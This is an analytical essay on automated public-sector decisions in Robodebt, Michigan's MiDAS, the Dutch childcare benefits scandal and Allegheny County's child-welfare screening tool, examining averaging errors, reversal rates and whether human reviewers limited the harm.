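A letter opened a review, which led to a debt only in some cases. Glenn reports that 126,571 people received debt notices under the online system in 2016. About 20 per cent of cases ended without a debt after the recipient made contact, which he found was similar to the share under the old process. If four in five of the old investigations ended in a debt, officers had raised about 16,000 debts a year. On that estimate, the online system produced about eight times as many in 2016, although it ran at full scale for only the last four months.

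Glenn reasonably objected to people calling this 20 per cent an error rate, since closing a review without a debt is not the same as issuing a wrong debt. But the figure isn't reassuring, because it covers only recipients who made contact, and only about 40 per cent did in the 2015 pilots. When the others didn't respond, the department could raise a debt without checking its figures against anything.

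### How averaging creates a false debt

Suppose a woman earns A$13,000 in the first half of the tax year, at A$1,000 a fortnight. She then loses her job, claims benefits for the remaining 13 fortnights and correctly reports no income. Her employer tells the tax office only that it paid her A$13,000 that year. The program divides this by the 26 fortnights in the year and assigns A$500 to each. She now seems to have hidden A$500 of income in every fortnight she received benefits.

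Suppose, as a simplification of the benefit rules, that the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight. The program then calculates that she was overpaid A$200 in each of 13 fortnights, or A$2,600 in total. The 10 per cent fee raises the demand to A$2,860, although she owes nothing.

The tax office had the right total for her income that year, but averaging it misstated when she earned it. The timing was decisive under Australian law because the benefit was meant to help people in the fortnights when they had little money. Averaging is reliable for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, but many people on benefits have casual or seasonal jobs.

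Averaging can also make a debt too small. A man might receive benefit all year and conceal the same A$13,000, again earned in the first half. Under the simplified rule, he was overpaid A$450 in each of 13 fortnights, or A$5,850. The program would calculate an overpayment of A$200 in each of 26 fortnights, or A$5,200. Glenn noted that averaging favoured some recipients and overstated the debts of others.

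An officer could have corrected the woman's case by looking at her final payslip. The program could also have avoided the error if the employer had given her employment dates, but employers were allowed to report their payments against the whole financial year. Detecting the mistake required asking for one more fact, not subtle judgment.

Under Robodebt the recipient had to supply that fact, sometimes about a job she had left five years earlier. The department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Many letters went to addresses that former recipients had left long before. The department kept its compliance team's telephone number off the letters to push people towards the website. Other recipients logged on and confirmed the yearly total because it was correct, but nothing warned them that the program would then average it and charge them.

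By 27 January 2017, the system had used averages to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those subject to it, according to the overview in barnoldlaw. This implies a total of about 131,000, close to the number who had received debt notices, so the 76 per cent is probably a share of people with debts, not of everyone who received a letter.

### Three years to the halt

By December 2016, about three months after Robodebt's full launch, newspapers were carrying many reports of false debts. The scheme continued even though the fault had been discovered.

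In 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, had already advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 did not mention averaging and stated that no new legislation was necessary. When the Ombudsman's office investigated in 2017, officials gave it a misleading explanation of the 2014 advice. Glenn's report then concluded that the debts were accurate "based on the information which is available" to the department, but the department had stopped collecting the information that would have exposed the errors. Ministers cited the report's conclusion for two years as proof that the scheme was lawful.

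The few recipients who appealed to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal had their debts reviewed by people who could overturn them. Tribunal members repeatedly set aside averaged debts, and LSJ reports that one decision, on 8 March 2017, found the averaging method itself unlawful. The department obeyed the orders in individual cases but kept averaging everyone else's income. It could do so quietly because the tribunal did not publish decisions at this level.

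The government changed its policy only after two recipients had gone to the Federal Court. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, wrote that averages could not establish a debt without other evidence that the person's income had been steady. On 19 November, three years and two months after the full launch, the minister announced that the department would no longer raise debts solely from averages. The court soon made a declaration to the same effect in the *Amato* case. About 81 per cent of the online reviews took place under the versions introduced from early 2017, when the fault was already public.

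In 2020 the government agreed to refund A$746 million to about 381,000 people, an average of about A$1,960 each. It also wrote off debts totalling A$1.751 billion. The refunds and write-offs covered every debt based wholly or partly on averages, and some of these people had probably been overpaid. The sums therefore measure how widely the department used averaging rather than how much money it wrongly claimed.

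The scheme lost money as well. In the Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*, the minister read out the Royal Commission's estimate that running the scheme and winding it back had cost A$971.4 million. After about A$406 million in savings, the net cost was A$565.2 million. Recipients also suffered harm that refunds could not undo. The Royal Commission described both families who received debt notices at Christmas and reports of a young man's suicide.

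### Officials who applied the same rule

IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the Royal Commission's conclusion that the automation, "removing the human element, was a key factor in the harm it did". This is plausible, but the department took officers out of the procedure at the same time as it accepted weaker evidence, made recipients disprove their debts and extended the reviews over many more years. Any one of these changes could have caused false debts on its own.

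Services Australia, as the department is now called, lists a manual version from 2015 as one of the Robodebt scheme's four versions. From July 2015, while programmers were still building the website, officers applied the new method by hand to 100,000 mismatches. If a recipient did not respond, they used the tax data to raise a debt. An official handled each case, but was allowed to raise debts in the same way the program later would.

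The manual version also suggests that removing officers explains only part of the 52-fold increase. Once officers no longer had to pursue employers for payroll records, they handled five times as many cases as before. If the department used roughly the same number of officers, weaker evidence accounts for a factor of five and the removal of officers for a further factor of about ten. Much of the old delay therefore disappeared when the department dropped the fact-finding, while officers still handled the cases.

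The later versions of Robodebt support the same conclusion. The website worked so badly that the department had to hire many temporary staff to handle enquiries, yet the department kept averaging incomes until the end of 2019. The extra staff may have reduced the share of averaged debts by helping people find payslips, but there is no published figure for these versions comparable to the 76 per cent from January 2017. The staff could not make the remaining averaged debts lawful, because a decision that correctly applies an unlawful rule is still unlawful, and officials instructed to use a rule have little room to override it. Australia's more recent aged care assessment also involves staff, but they must accept the algorithm's result.

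Even with the faulty rule, keeping the old rate of 20,000 reviews a year would have protected people, because the department would have completed about 63,000 reviews between September 2016 and November 2019 instead of 1.15 million. But those 63,000 people would still have been subject to the same defective calculation. Keeping the old requirement to obtain payslips would have helped everyone whose case the department opened, and it would have made the higher number of reviews unaffordable.

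Caseworkers did not choose averaging, so it would have been wrong to hold one responsible for each debt. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) examined six people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it. It found that Mark Withnell, a manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officers in 2015 while they were preparing the Cabinet proposal, and that Serena Wilson, an official at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The commission called both acts serious corrupt conduct but referred neither person to prosecutors, because their main admissions were not admissible in a criminal trial. It cleared the other four, including Scott Morrison, who had approved the development of the proposal as minister and later became prime minister.

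The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) shared this concern with the rule itself in its recommendations on automated decisions. It called for a clear route to review, plain explanations of how a system works, publication of business rules and algorithms for independent experts to examine, and a body to audit automated decisions. It did not call for an official to approve each debt. If experts had read the business rules in 2016, they could have spotted the averaging before the department sent any letters, whereas an official approving debts one at a time might have taken it for normal practice.

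### Michigan's automatic findings of fraud

The Australian program issued debt claims. The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), used by the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency, issued both debt claims and fraud findings. According to Government Technology, MiDAS ran without staff checks from 1 October 2013 to 7 August 2015 and handled cases dating back as far as 2007.

According to a lawyer for unemployed workers who spoke to Michigan Public (2015), MiDAS flagged claims in which the claimant's information differed from the employer's, then quickly issued a finding of fraud. Michigan's penalty was four times the alleged overpayment, so a claimant accused of receiving US$1,000 too much owed US$5,000, plus interest. The agency found fraud in more than 26,000 cases in 2014, over five times its yearly average.

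Even a correctly identified mismatch is weak evidence of fraud. It may mean a claimant received too much, but fraud requires that she intended to deceive the agency. She might have misread the form, or her employer might have made a mistake. An investigator could ask her what happened and judge whether her answer was credible. MiDAS had only the two records, and the difference between them was the same whether she had lied or made an honest mistake.

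Michigan's agency also averaged wages, much as Robodebt did. Employers reported wages by quarter, while claimants reported them by week. Suppose a man earns US$6,500 in the first eight weeks of a 13-week quarter and then claims benefit for the last five. Spreading his wages over the quarter gives him US$500 a week, including the five weeks when he earned nothing. The agency would treat this as evidence that he had worked during his claim and concealed his wages.

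As the findings brought in money, the state's fund for penalties and interest grew from just over US$3 million in 2011 to about US$155 million in 2016, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The agency therefore had little financial reason to look for errors, although the fund's growth should have raised suspicion.

### Error rates with and without an investigator

The best-known figure about MiDAS, that 93 per cent of its fraud findings were wrong, comes from the state's first review. Reviewers examined 22,427 of 53,633 cases and found no fraud in 20,965, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). The agency later said that the computer had decided the cases reviewed in 2016 by itself.

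The state then reviewed the remaining 62,784 fraud findings, which nobody had appealed. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) separates those the computer made alone from those it passed to an investigator.

| Final review, August 2017 | Computer alone | Referred to an investigator |
|---|---:|---:|
| Findings reviewed | 40,195 | 22,589 |
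| Share reversed | 85% | 44% |
| Number reversed (approximate) | 34,200 | 9,900 |

The state reversed 85 per cent of the fraud findings that the computer made alone, and about 70 per cent once the other cases are included. If all 22,427 cases from the first review were decided by the computer alone, the remaining 17,800 or so in that group had a reversal rate of roughly 74 per cent. The early cases were apparently worse than the later ones, and people who apply the first review's 93 per cent to the whole system overstate its errors.

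Claimants whose fraud findings were reversed could still owe money. The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. The fourfold penalty was wrong in those cases, even if the person had to repay the benefits. Some findings were also reversed for lack of proof. The U.S. Department of Labor had disallowed the averaging of quarterly wages, so reviewers cancelled findings based on it unless the employer supplied weekly figures, which employers often did not do. Findings against a few people who had concealed their wages may have been cancelled for this reason.

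The drop in the reversal rate from 85 to 44 per cent may reflect differences between the two groups of cases, which were not assigned at random, rather than the investigators' work. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017) describes the second group as cases that had later involved both staff and contact with the claimant. People who answered the agency's questions may have differed from those who did not, and the agency may have referred cases in which the evidence was stronger from the start. Either could lower the reversal rate even if investigators caught no errors.

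The figures could also understate how useful investigators were, because the review covered only cases that ended in a fraud penalty. Flagged cases that investigators examined and dropped did not appear in the table.

Suppose MiDAS flags 1,000 cases and 850 of the flags are wrong. If the computer decides alone, all 1,000 become findings and 85 per cent of them are wrong. If investigators confirm all 150 correct flags and reject 732 of the wrong ones, 268 findings remain, of which 118, or 44 per cent, are wrong. In that case the investigators caught 86 per cent of the errors, but investigators who caught none would produce the same 44 per cent if only 44 per cent of the flags they received were wrong. The state would have to publish how many referred cases ended without a penalty to show which explanation is closer to the truth.

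The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives interim results for 14,454 cases with some staff involvement. Reviewers had reversed 6,872 of them. In 72 per cent of the reversals, the agency had averaged wages over a quarter. In another 15 per cent, the reviewers reached the claimant and learned something new, and in 7.5 per cent the agency had received relevant information after the original decision. In most of the remaining reversals, there had been no overpayment.

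Without the reversals for averaging, reviewers would have overturned about 13 per cent of these cases instead of 47.5 per cent. Thirteen per cent is still a high error rate for fraud accusations. But the difference suggests that staff in Michigan, like the Australian officers in 2015, did the most damage when they applied the agency's method, and that a better rule would have prevented more of their errors than checking each file more closely.

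From August 2015, trained employees made every finding of fraud at the Michigan agency. In the year to September 2016, the administrative law judges who hear appeals against the agency still reversed or modified 41 per cent of all the decisions that came before them, including some that did not concern fraud. The error rate across all decisions was presumably much lower, because people are more likely to appeal against a decision they think is wrong and often bring new evidence to the hearing. The figure does show how much difference a hearing can make even when a person made the original decision.

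### The settlements

In February 2017, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency ended a federal lawsuit by agreeing to keep reforms it had already made. According to the agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017), trained staff had to review every potential fraud case, employers had to provide wage records that let the agency assign wages to particular weeks, and the agency had to delay collection while an appeal was pending. The weekly records would have prevented many false findings even if the computer had continued to issue fraud findings. Delaying collection gave claimants time to correct an error before they lost money.

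Claimants also sued for compensation in the Michigan courts, arguing in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* that the agency had taken their wages and tax refunds without proper notice or a chance to be heard, in breach of the state constitution's guarantee of due process. The agency replied that they had sued too late. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court held that the time limit ran from when the agency took the money, not from the earlier notice of fraud. In 2022 it held that the claimants could seek damages from the state for a violation of their right to due process. They did not have to identify an official who had personally decided their cases, which many could not have done because no official had made the decision.

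The case ended in a US$20 million settlement, for which the wrongly accused had waited nearly nine years. The University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) reports that the state was to refund claimants more than it had falsely claimed from them. The school puts the number of people wrongly accused at about 40,000, which was also the agency's early estimate of everyone whose case was under review, including people whose findings it later upheld. The final review covered 49,910 people, some with more than one case, and its reversal rates suggest that somewhat over 30,000 of them had been wrongly accused.

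## Dutch childcare benefits, where staff decided and harm still spread

In the Netherlands, unlike in Australia and Michigan, officials reviewed the childcare benefit applications that software had selected and decided whether to treat the parents as fraudsters. Tens of thousands of families were still harmed, which is hard to reconcile with the expectation that an official will limit the damage.

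### A benefit paid in advance

Since 2005 the Dutch state has paid part of the day-care costs of parents who work or study. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), a low-income family can receive up to 96 per cent of its costs and a high-income family 33.3 per cent. Toeslagen, the benefits division of the tax administration, pays the money in advance and works out the exact entitlement afterwards. Between 543,000 and 634,000 households received the benefit each year from 2016 to 2018, according to the *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021) of the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens.

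Advance payment suits parents who could not afford to pay the day-care centre and then reclaim the money. But parents who are later found not to be entitled to the benefit have usually already spent it.

In 2004 the Council of State, which advises the Dutch government on bills, recommended a hardship clause that would let Toeslagen depart from the standard rules in unforeseen or distressing cases. The cabinet refused, arguing that Toeslagen had so many payments to make that it would have to work like a machine, and that exceptions would disrupt this. Parliament considered adding the clause itself but passed the law without it. This account comes from *Ongekend onrecht* (Parlementaire ondervragingscommissie Kinderopvangtoeslag, 2020), the report of a parliamentary committee that questioned ministers and senior officials under oath. Legislators had therefore restricted officials' freedom to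 make exceptions eight years before Toeslagen introduced its risk model.

### A hundred files a month

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens described the procedure in a July 2020 investigation report. Software calculated each award from the details the parent had entered and prepared a draft decision. Once a month, it turned the waiting drafts into formal decisions without an official's involvement. Before each monthly run, Toeslagen held back a small number of drafts for staff to examine, and from 2013 it used a "risk classification model" to choose some of them.

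Toeslagen trained the model on examples of correct and incorrect applications. This produced a scorecard with a value for each of several dozen indicators, such as the number of children and the distance between home and the day-care centre. The model added up each application's values to get a risk score between 0 and 1. Only an application that matched several indicators could score highly. Each month staff received the 100 highest-scoring applications, although Toeslagen also said that in principle staff checked every application scoring above 0.8 and then some with lower scores.

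The director of Toeslagen gave a sensible reason for this. If staff corrected a mistake while the benefit was still being paid in advance, the parent would not face a large repayment at the end of the year.

A reviewer could check the details without contacting the parent, or could telephone her, ask for documents or invite her to the counter. If everything was in order, he released the payment with any arrears. The score was advisory because he could lawfully conclude that a high-scoring application was correct. But he could not see which indicators had produced the score, whereas the Austrian advisers could at least read an explanation of how their program had classified someone.

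Without the explanation, a reviewer might judge the file independently, or he might assume that something was wrong and keep looking until he found it. Either way, he had no means of noticing faults in the model, including a serious one. From March 2016 at the latest until October 2018, one of the model's indicators was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen.

The finance minister later said that Toeslagen had added this indicator because of what staff found in earlier checks. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens held that it was discriminatory. Foreigners who live in the Netherlands lawfully can receive the benefit, so an indicator that combined nationality with registration or a residence permit would have been more relevant. The government told Amnesty International that considering citizenship did not amount to using nationality as a risk factor, but some parents' scores still went up because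 they were not Dutch.

### Most of the harm began elsewhere

At 100 files a month, the model would have sent staff 8,400 files from 2013 through 2019. By June 2021, 42,000 parents had come forward as victims. Even if every selected file had led to a wrongful demand against a different parent, the model would account for only a fifth of these parents. The estimate is rough, because Toeslagen may have reviewed more than 100 files in some months and some of the 42,000 may not have been wronged, but most of the victims probably came to Toeslagen's attention in other ways. Amnesty International calls the model a small but important part of the affair.

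Officials also investigated parents in groups. In 2013 the tax administration set up teams to pursue "facilitators", people or businesses suspected of helping others commit fraud, and the teams also investigated the parents who used them. Officials called this the "80/20" approach, which suggests that they expected a minority of the parents to be innocent. According to the parliamentary committee, officials accepted the risk of acting against honest parents who had no chance of escaping. In August 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families in one such case. An official advisory committee concluded in 2019 that the tax administration had been institutionally biased against them.

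In 2014, after a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, officials requested extra data on all 6,074 Ghanaian nationals who had applied for the benefit. No risk score had prompted the search. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found no evidence in such searches that nationality helped to detect organised fraud. Officials can evidently discriminate without an algorithm, and they can do it quickly when they investigate a whole group. The usual argument that officials work slowly assumes that they handle one file at a time.

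### From a missing signature to a five-figure debt

Amnesty International reports that when the model selected a parent's application, her payments stopped immediately. A reviewer then asked her for documents to prove that she was entitled to the benefit. Parents who asked what was missing or wrong often received no answer, which made it very hard to complete or correct their files.

Many of the faults reviewers found were small, such as an unsigned contract with the day-care centre or a parental contribution that was late or slightly too low. Toeslagen treated such faults as a reason to reclaim the entire benefit, a practice known as the "all-or-nothing" approach.

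Suppose a mother's day-care costs are €15,000 a year and she receives 96 per cent, or €14,400. She should pay the remaining €600 but pays only €300. The centre has received €14,700, or 98 per cent of its bill. If Toeslagen reduced her benefit in proportion, she would owe €288. Under the all-or-nothing approach she owes €14,400, 50 times as much. A high-income parent with the same bill and the same shortfall would owe about €5,000, because he had received less. The largest debts therefore often fell on the families least able to pay them.

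Toeslagen then used the size of the debt as evidence of the parent's intentions. It recorded "intent or gross negligence" by default for anyone it had labelled a fraudster who owed more than €3,000 or had received more than €10,000 a year. A parent with this record could not repay in instalments. According to Amnesty International, the only purpose of the €3,000 threshold was to deal faster with thousands of requests for payment plans. The mother in the example exceeds both thresholds, although her only fault was a shortfall of €300. Dutch officials inferred intent from the amount alone, whereas the program in Michigan had inferred fraud from a mismatch between two records.

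Real debts could be far larger than hers. In *Speech Michiel van Nispen* (2024), van Nispen, who chaired a later parliamentary inquiry, quoted Dulce Gonçalves Tavares, a mother whom the tax administration had told to repay €125,000. Other parents lost their homes or jobs, and some marriages broke down. *Erfenis van onrecht* (2025), by the Commissie Toeslagen en Uithuisplaatsingen, covers the lasting effects on children whom the authorities had taken from affected families and placed in care.

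Parents could appeal, but the administrative courts generally accepted full recovery. The Council of State, the country's highest court for benefits cases, abandoned the all-or-nothing approach only on 23 October 2019. The parliamentary committee concluded that the statute had never compelled such harsh treatment. It accused the administrative courts of reasoning away general principles of good administration that should have protected people in need.

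In August 2013, an official at the Ministry of Social Affairs warned that full recovery was a heavy punishment for parents who had acted in ignorance. The Council of State changed course six years later. Slow decisions are meant to let people notice faults early, but the early warning did not help the parents because the ministries kept demanding full recovery.

### Harm before any decision

The score was advisory for the reviewer's decision, but selection stopped the mother's payments before he opened her file, so the model's output was binding for the suspension. If the Court of Justice's reasoning in *SCHUFA* applies here, the selection itself may count as a solely automated decision, since losing the money significantly affects a parent even if an official later restores it.

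Suppose the mother receives €1,200 a month and the review takes three months. She has to find €3,600 or take her child out of day care. If the reviewer clears her, she gets the withheld money, but by then she may have lost the day-care place or her job. The review may also have caused her to fall behind with the centre's bills, and incomplete payment was one of the faults it was meant to detect and for which Toeslagen demanded everything back.

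Selecting one group for review more often is harmful even when reviewers treat every file alike. Suppose 1,000 Dutch and 1,000 foreign parents apply, and 20 per cent of each group have made a small mistake. Staff review 20 of the Dutch applications and 60 of the foreign ones. Applying the same standard to both, they find 4 mistakes among the Dutch parents and 12 among the foreign ones. Three times as many foreign parents lose their benefit, although both groups made mistakes at the same rate.

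These results can then make the model worse. If programmers count the unreviewed applications as correct and train the model on all 2,000, the training data will show mistakes in 0.4 per cent of Dutch applications and 1.2 per cent of foreign ones. Foreign parents will seem to make mistakes three times as often because staff reviewed three times as many of their files. To avoid this, an agency would have to review some applications at random and compare error rates only among reviewed files.

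An agency with few reviewers has a good reason to select cases by risk, because random checks find fewer mistakes and inconvenience more people who have made none. But that argument depends on the check doing little harm to the person being checked. Toeslagen could have kept paying parents during the review. It would have paid some people who were not entitled to the money, but honest parents would have lost only the time it took to find their documents.

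### Many officials, one instruction

The Dutch officials were all applying the same harsh rule, so their errors spread across many caseworkers' files. Suppose officials decide 40,000 files and get 5 per cent, or 2,000, wrong, and all 2,000 parents object. If the mistakes are individual slips, a second official with the same error rate would correct all but about 100. If the mistakes come from a shared instruction, the second official follows it too, and all 2,000 decisions stay wrong.

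More reviewers would not have helped without permission to depart from the instruction or a judge willing to overrule it. Toeslagen also had a financial incentive not to change its practice. According to Amnesty International, the tax administration had to show that its new fraud controls recovered enough money to cover their cost, which rewarded it for reclaiming money whether or not the accusation was right.

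Shared instructions help officials treat parents consistently. If one official had demanded only €288 from the mother while colleagues demanded the full amount from other parents, the outcome would have depended on who opened the file. A hardship clause avoids this inconsistency by making the exception part of the rule. It would have cost money, as the cabinet feared in 2004, but perhaps not much. If 2 per cent of 600,000 households had needed an exception and each had taken an official four hours, Toeslagen would have needed about 30 more full-time staff.

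The parliamentary committee's mandate excluded junior officials, as well as blacklists and risk profiles. Its report therefore does little to establish how many caseworkers thought the rule unjust, or what happened to those who objected. Amnesty International mentions whistle-blowers among those whose warnings the authorities failed to act on.

### What rejecting the score could have changed

| Cause of harm | Could a reviewer have prevented it by rejecting the score? |
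|---|---|
| Selection by the model | Partly; he could approve the application, but only after her payments had stopped |
| Group investigations and nationality searches | No; officials could start these without a score |
| Full recovery for small faults | No; it followed from the fault, whatever the score |
| Record of "intent or gross negligence" | No; it followed from fixed amounts |
| Courts that upheld full recovery | No; the judges accepted the practice itself |

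The score's advisory status protected parents whose applications were entirely correct, provided that the reviewer recognised this. It did much less for parents who had made a small mistake. The model had correctly predicted that their applications were incorrect, so a conscientious reviewer had no reason to reject the score. A more accurate model would have flagged more of these parents, and the all-or-nothing approach would then have ruined more of them.

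If recovery had been proportional, the same model and reviewers could have done roughly what the director of Toeslagen intended. The agency would have found the mother's mistake early and asked her for €288. The citizenship indicator would still have been discriminatory, and the suspension of payments would still have hurt her, but her shortfall would not have become a debt of €14,400.

The shortage of reviewers, rather than their judgment, probably protected some families by limiting how many the model could expose to full recovery. Automatic demands to every parent with a high score might have reached many more people, as Robodebt's letters did.

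### Who answered for the decisions

The parents could hold a public authority, Toeslagen, responsible for the decisions on their benefits. The finance minister was responsible for Toeslagen, and the social affairs minister was responsible for the conditions of the benefit. The parliamentary committee lists this division between ministries among the explanations for the delay in helping parents, along with court rulings upholding the practice, but it accepted none of the explanations as an excuse.

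Chris van Dam, who chaired the parliamentary inquiry into the childcare benefits affair, said in *Toespraak Chris van Dam bij de presentatie van het verslag* (2020) that ministers and senior officials had had several opportunities to prevent, reduce or repair the harm. The whole cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021. In a debate four days later, a member of parliament warned that replacing one or a few people would not solve the problem (Tweede Kamer, *Verklaring van de minister-president en verslag van de ondervragingscommissie Kinderopvangtoeslag*, 2021).

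The cabinet's resignation acknowledged collective political responsibility but did not establish which officials had acted wrongly. The same cabinet stayed on as a caretaker government for much of that year. Amnesty International cites a newspaper report from the week before the resignation that prosecutors would not open a criminal investigation into the tax administration.

The data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, did impose fines, but on institutions, which pay them with public money, so no official paid personally. In November 2021 it fined the finance minister €2.75 million for storing dual nationalities unnecessarily, for the citizenship indicator and for using nationality to look for organised fraud. It counted the tax administration's conduct during the investigation as an aggravating factor. In July 2017 the director-general had told the authority that Toeslagen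 held no data on the dual nationality of Dutch applicants and did not use nationality to select applicants for extra checks. Toeslagen corrected these statements only in April 2019. In April 2022 the authority imposed a further fine of €3.7 million for a register of suspected fraudsters that had no legal basis and contained incorrect data, according to the law firm Holla's timeline, *Tijdlijn 5 jaar AVG* (2023).

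The government promised every wrongly accused parent at least €30,000 in compensation, and Rijksoverheid's *Kamerbrief met reactie kabinet op rapport 'Ongekend onrecht'* (2021) included a scheme to pay a fixed sum quickly. By June 2021, 19,000 parents had received €30,000 or more, a total of at least €570 million. The two fines together amount to about 1 per cent of that. Amnesty International warned that some parents would wait years for their money and that the scheme did not compensate anyone specifically for discrimination.

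The second parliamentary inquiry reported in February 2024 and spread the blame even more widely. All three branches of government had been blind to their unjust treatment of citizens, according to the House of Representatives' *Parliamentary committee of inquiry into Fraud Policy and Public Service Provision*. That seems fair, since parliament passed the law, Toeslagen applied it harshly and the courts upheld the practice. But if everyone is to blame, the next reviewer with a selected file has little reason to expect to be held responsible for the decision.

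The Netherlands has also not settled how its tax administration may select people for review. In *Verzoek tot het maken van een plan* (2025), Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens urged the tax administration to plan how it would test its automated selection tools against Article 22 of the GDPR, among other rules. The tax administration delivered a plan by the 1 December 2025 deadline (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Beoordeling Plan van Aanpak*, 2026). In May 2026, NL Times reported in *recipients of childcare benefits with dual nationality* (2026) that a commission had urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination.

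## Child-protection screening in Allegheny County, where staff could reject the score

Hotline workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, decide whether the county should investigate a family for possible child abuse or neglect. A program scores the family's risk, and workers often go against the score. Unlike the Dutch reviewers, who could reject a risk score but still had to apply a harsh rule on repayment, they are not bound by a comparable rule. The county has let outside researchers examine its records, so there is unusually good evidence on when workers go against the score and whether they are right.

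### From the call to the decision

The hotline receives about 15,000 calls a year, according to *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021). Staff "screen in" the reports that the county should investigate and "screen out" the rest. The county cannot investigate every family, and an investigation burdens the people involved, but a child may die if staff screen out the wrong call. A benefits office that is unsure about a claim can keep paying while it checks, but a hotline worker has no equally safe option because delay may leave a child in danger.

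State law requires the county to investigate some reports, such as those of sexual abuse or bodily injury. For most others, staff have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since August 2016. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) describes the tool's first version, which combined two statistical models. One estimated the probability that someone would report the child again within two years if staff screened out the call. The other estimated the probability that the county would place the child in foster care within two years if it investigated. Both used county records about the children and adults in the report, including earlier child welfare cases, criminal history, public benefits and behavioural health care.

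The program converted each probability into a score from 1 to 20. Staff saw only the highest score across both models and all the children in the report. A score of 15 or more counted as high risk, and 9 or less as low. If any child's foster care score reached 18, the screen showed a "mandatory screen-in". Despite the name, a supervisor could still screen out the report after documenting the reasons. For most families, the score was only advice to consider, and staff needed no special approval to investigate a family with a low score.

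A caseworker gathered the information and recommended a decision before she ran the tool and saw the score. A supervisor then read the report together with the score and made the final decision.

### Seventeen months of wrong scores

From the launch until December 2017, a fault in the tool gave some families the wrong score. Database queries returned zero for some inputs that should have had other values, so the calculation could omit part of a family's history. Most scores were still correct or close to correct. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used the fault to study how staff responded to wrong scores, a test that would have been unethical to set up deliberately. They recalculated what each score should have been and checked whether staff had followed the one they were shown.

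They compared decisions made in the 19 months before the launch with those made in the 17 months after it. They left out reports without a score, reports that the law required the county to investigate, and families already under investigation. The remaining 11,802 reports contained 27,575 records of individual children.

Staff paid attention to the tool. They still investigated about 45 per cent of reports after its launch, probably because the county investigates as many as it has staff for, but they chose different ones. Among families whose correct score called for the mandatory label, the share investigated rose from 58 to 71 per cent.

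| What the screen showed | Share investigated |
|---|---:|
| Mandatory label, all reports | 66% |
| Mandatory label that appeared by mistake | 57% |
| Score of 11–15, correct score higher | almost 60% |
| Score of 11–15, other reports | about 30% |

Staff rejected 43 per cent of the mistaken labels, compared with 34 per cent of all labels, but they still investigated more than half of the mislabelled families. Some of those investigations were probably justified, since a family whose correct score was 17 was not low-risk.

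Staff did better when the score was too low. Among families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated those whose score was too low about twice as often as the others. Of the families investigated, the county opened a case for more than half of those with too low a score, but for only 15 per cent of the others, so staff seem to have picked out families who needed help.

A worker who decides from the file will depart from a faulty score without suspecting that it is wrong. This protects the family as well as noticing the error would, but nobody learns that the program is broken. De-Arteaga and colleagues think workers might have spotted the problem if the screen had shown the inputs as well as the score.

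Some of the apparent skill may also be an artefact of the recalculation. The county's information about a family changes over time, for instance when it identifies a different adult as the perpetrator, and an investigation can cause such changes. Staff might have investigated a family with a low score and learned something worrying, which then raised the score the researchers later calculated. The researchers expected these changes to matter less than the faulty queries.

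But such changes might help explain why the investigation rate for families who should have had the mandatory label rose by 13 percentage points after the launch. The label itself seems to have made little difference, since staff investigated these families about as often when the screen showed a much lower score as when it showed the label.

The fault also provided evidence about how staff handled only one kind of error, a missing record. Staff could look up the record in the county's databases, but they would have found it much harder to notice that the model gave too much weight to a correct one.

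### What the score would have done alone

Cheng and colleagues compared the workers' decisions with a hypothetical policy of investigating every child with a score of 15 or more. They first reported that the gap in investigation rates between Black and white children was 20 percentage points under the score alone and 9 points under the workers' decisions. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues repeated the calculations in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (2022) after the county supplied corrected data.

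| Share investigated, corrected data | Black children | White children | Gap in points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Score alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

Workers reduced the racial gap only in comparison with a policy the county never adopted. The gap barely changed compared with their own earlier decisions. They seem to have made decisions much as they had before with respect to race, which kept the score from widening the gap.

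The comparison depends partly on the cut-off. Cheng and colleagues chose 15 partly because it would have produced about as many investigations as staff actually opened. In the corrected data, however, the score alone would have led to investigations of 59 per cent of the Black and white children, whereas staff investigated 47 per cent. A cut-off of 15 also gave one of the largest racial gaps of any they tried, although in the original data the score's gap was larger than the workers' at every cut-off from 10 to 20.

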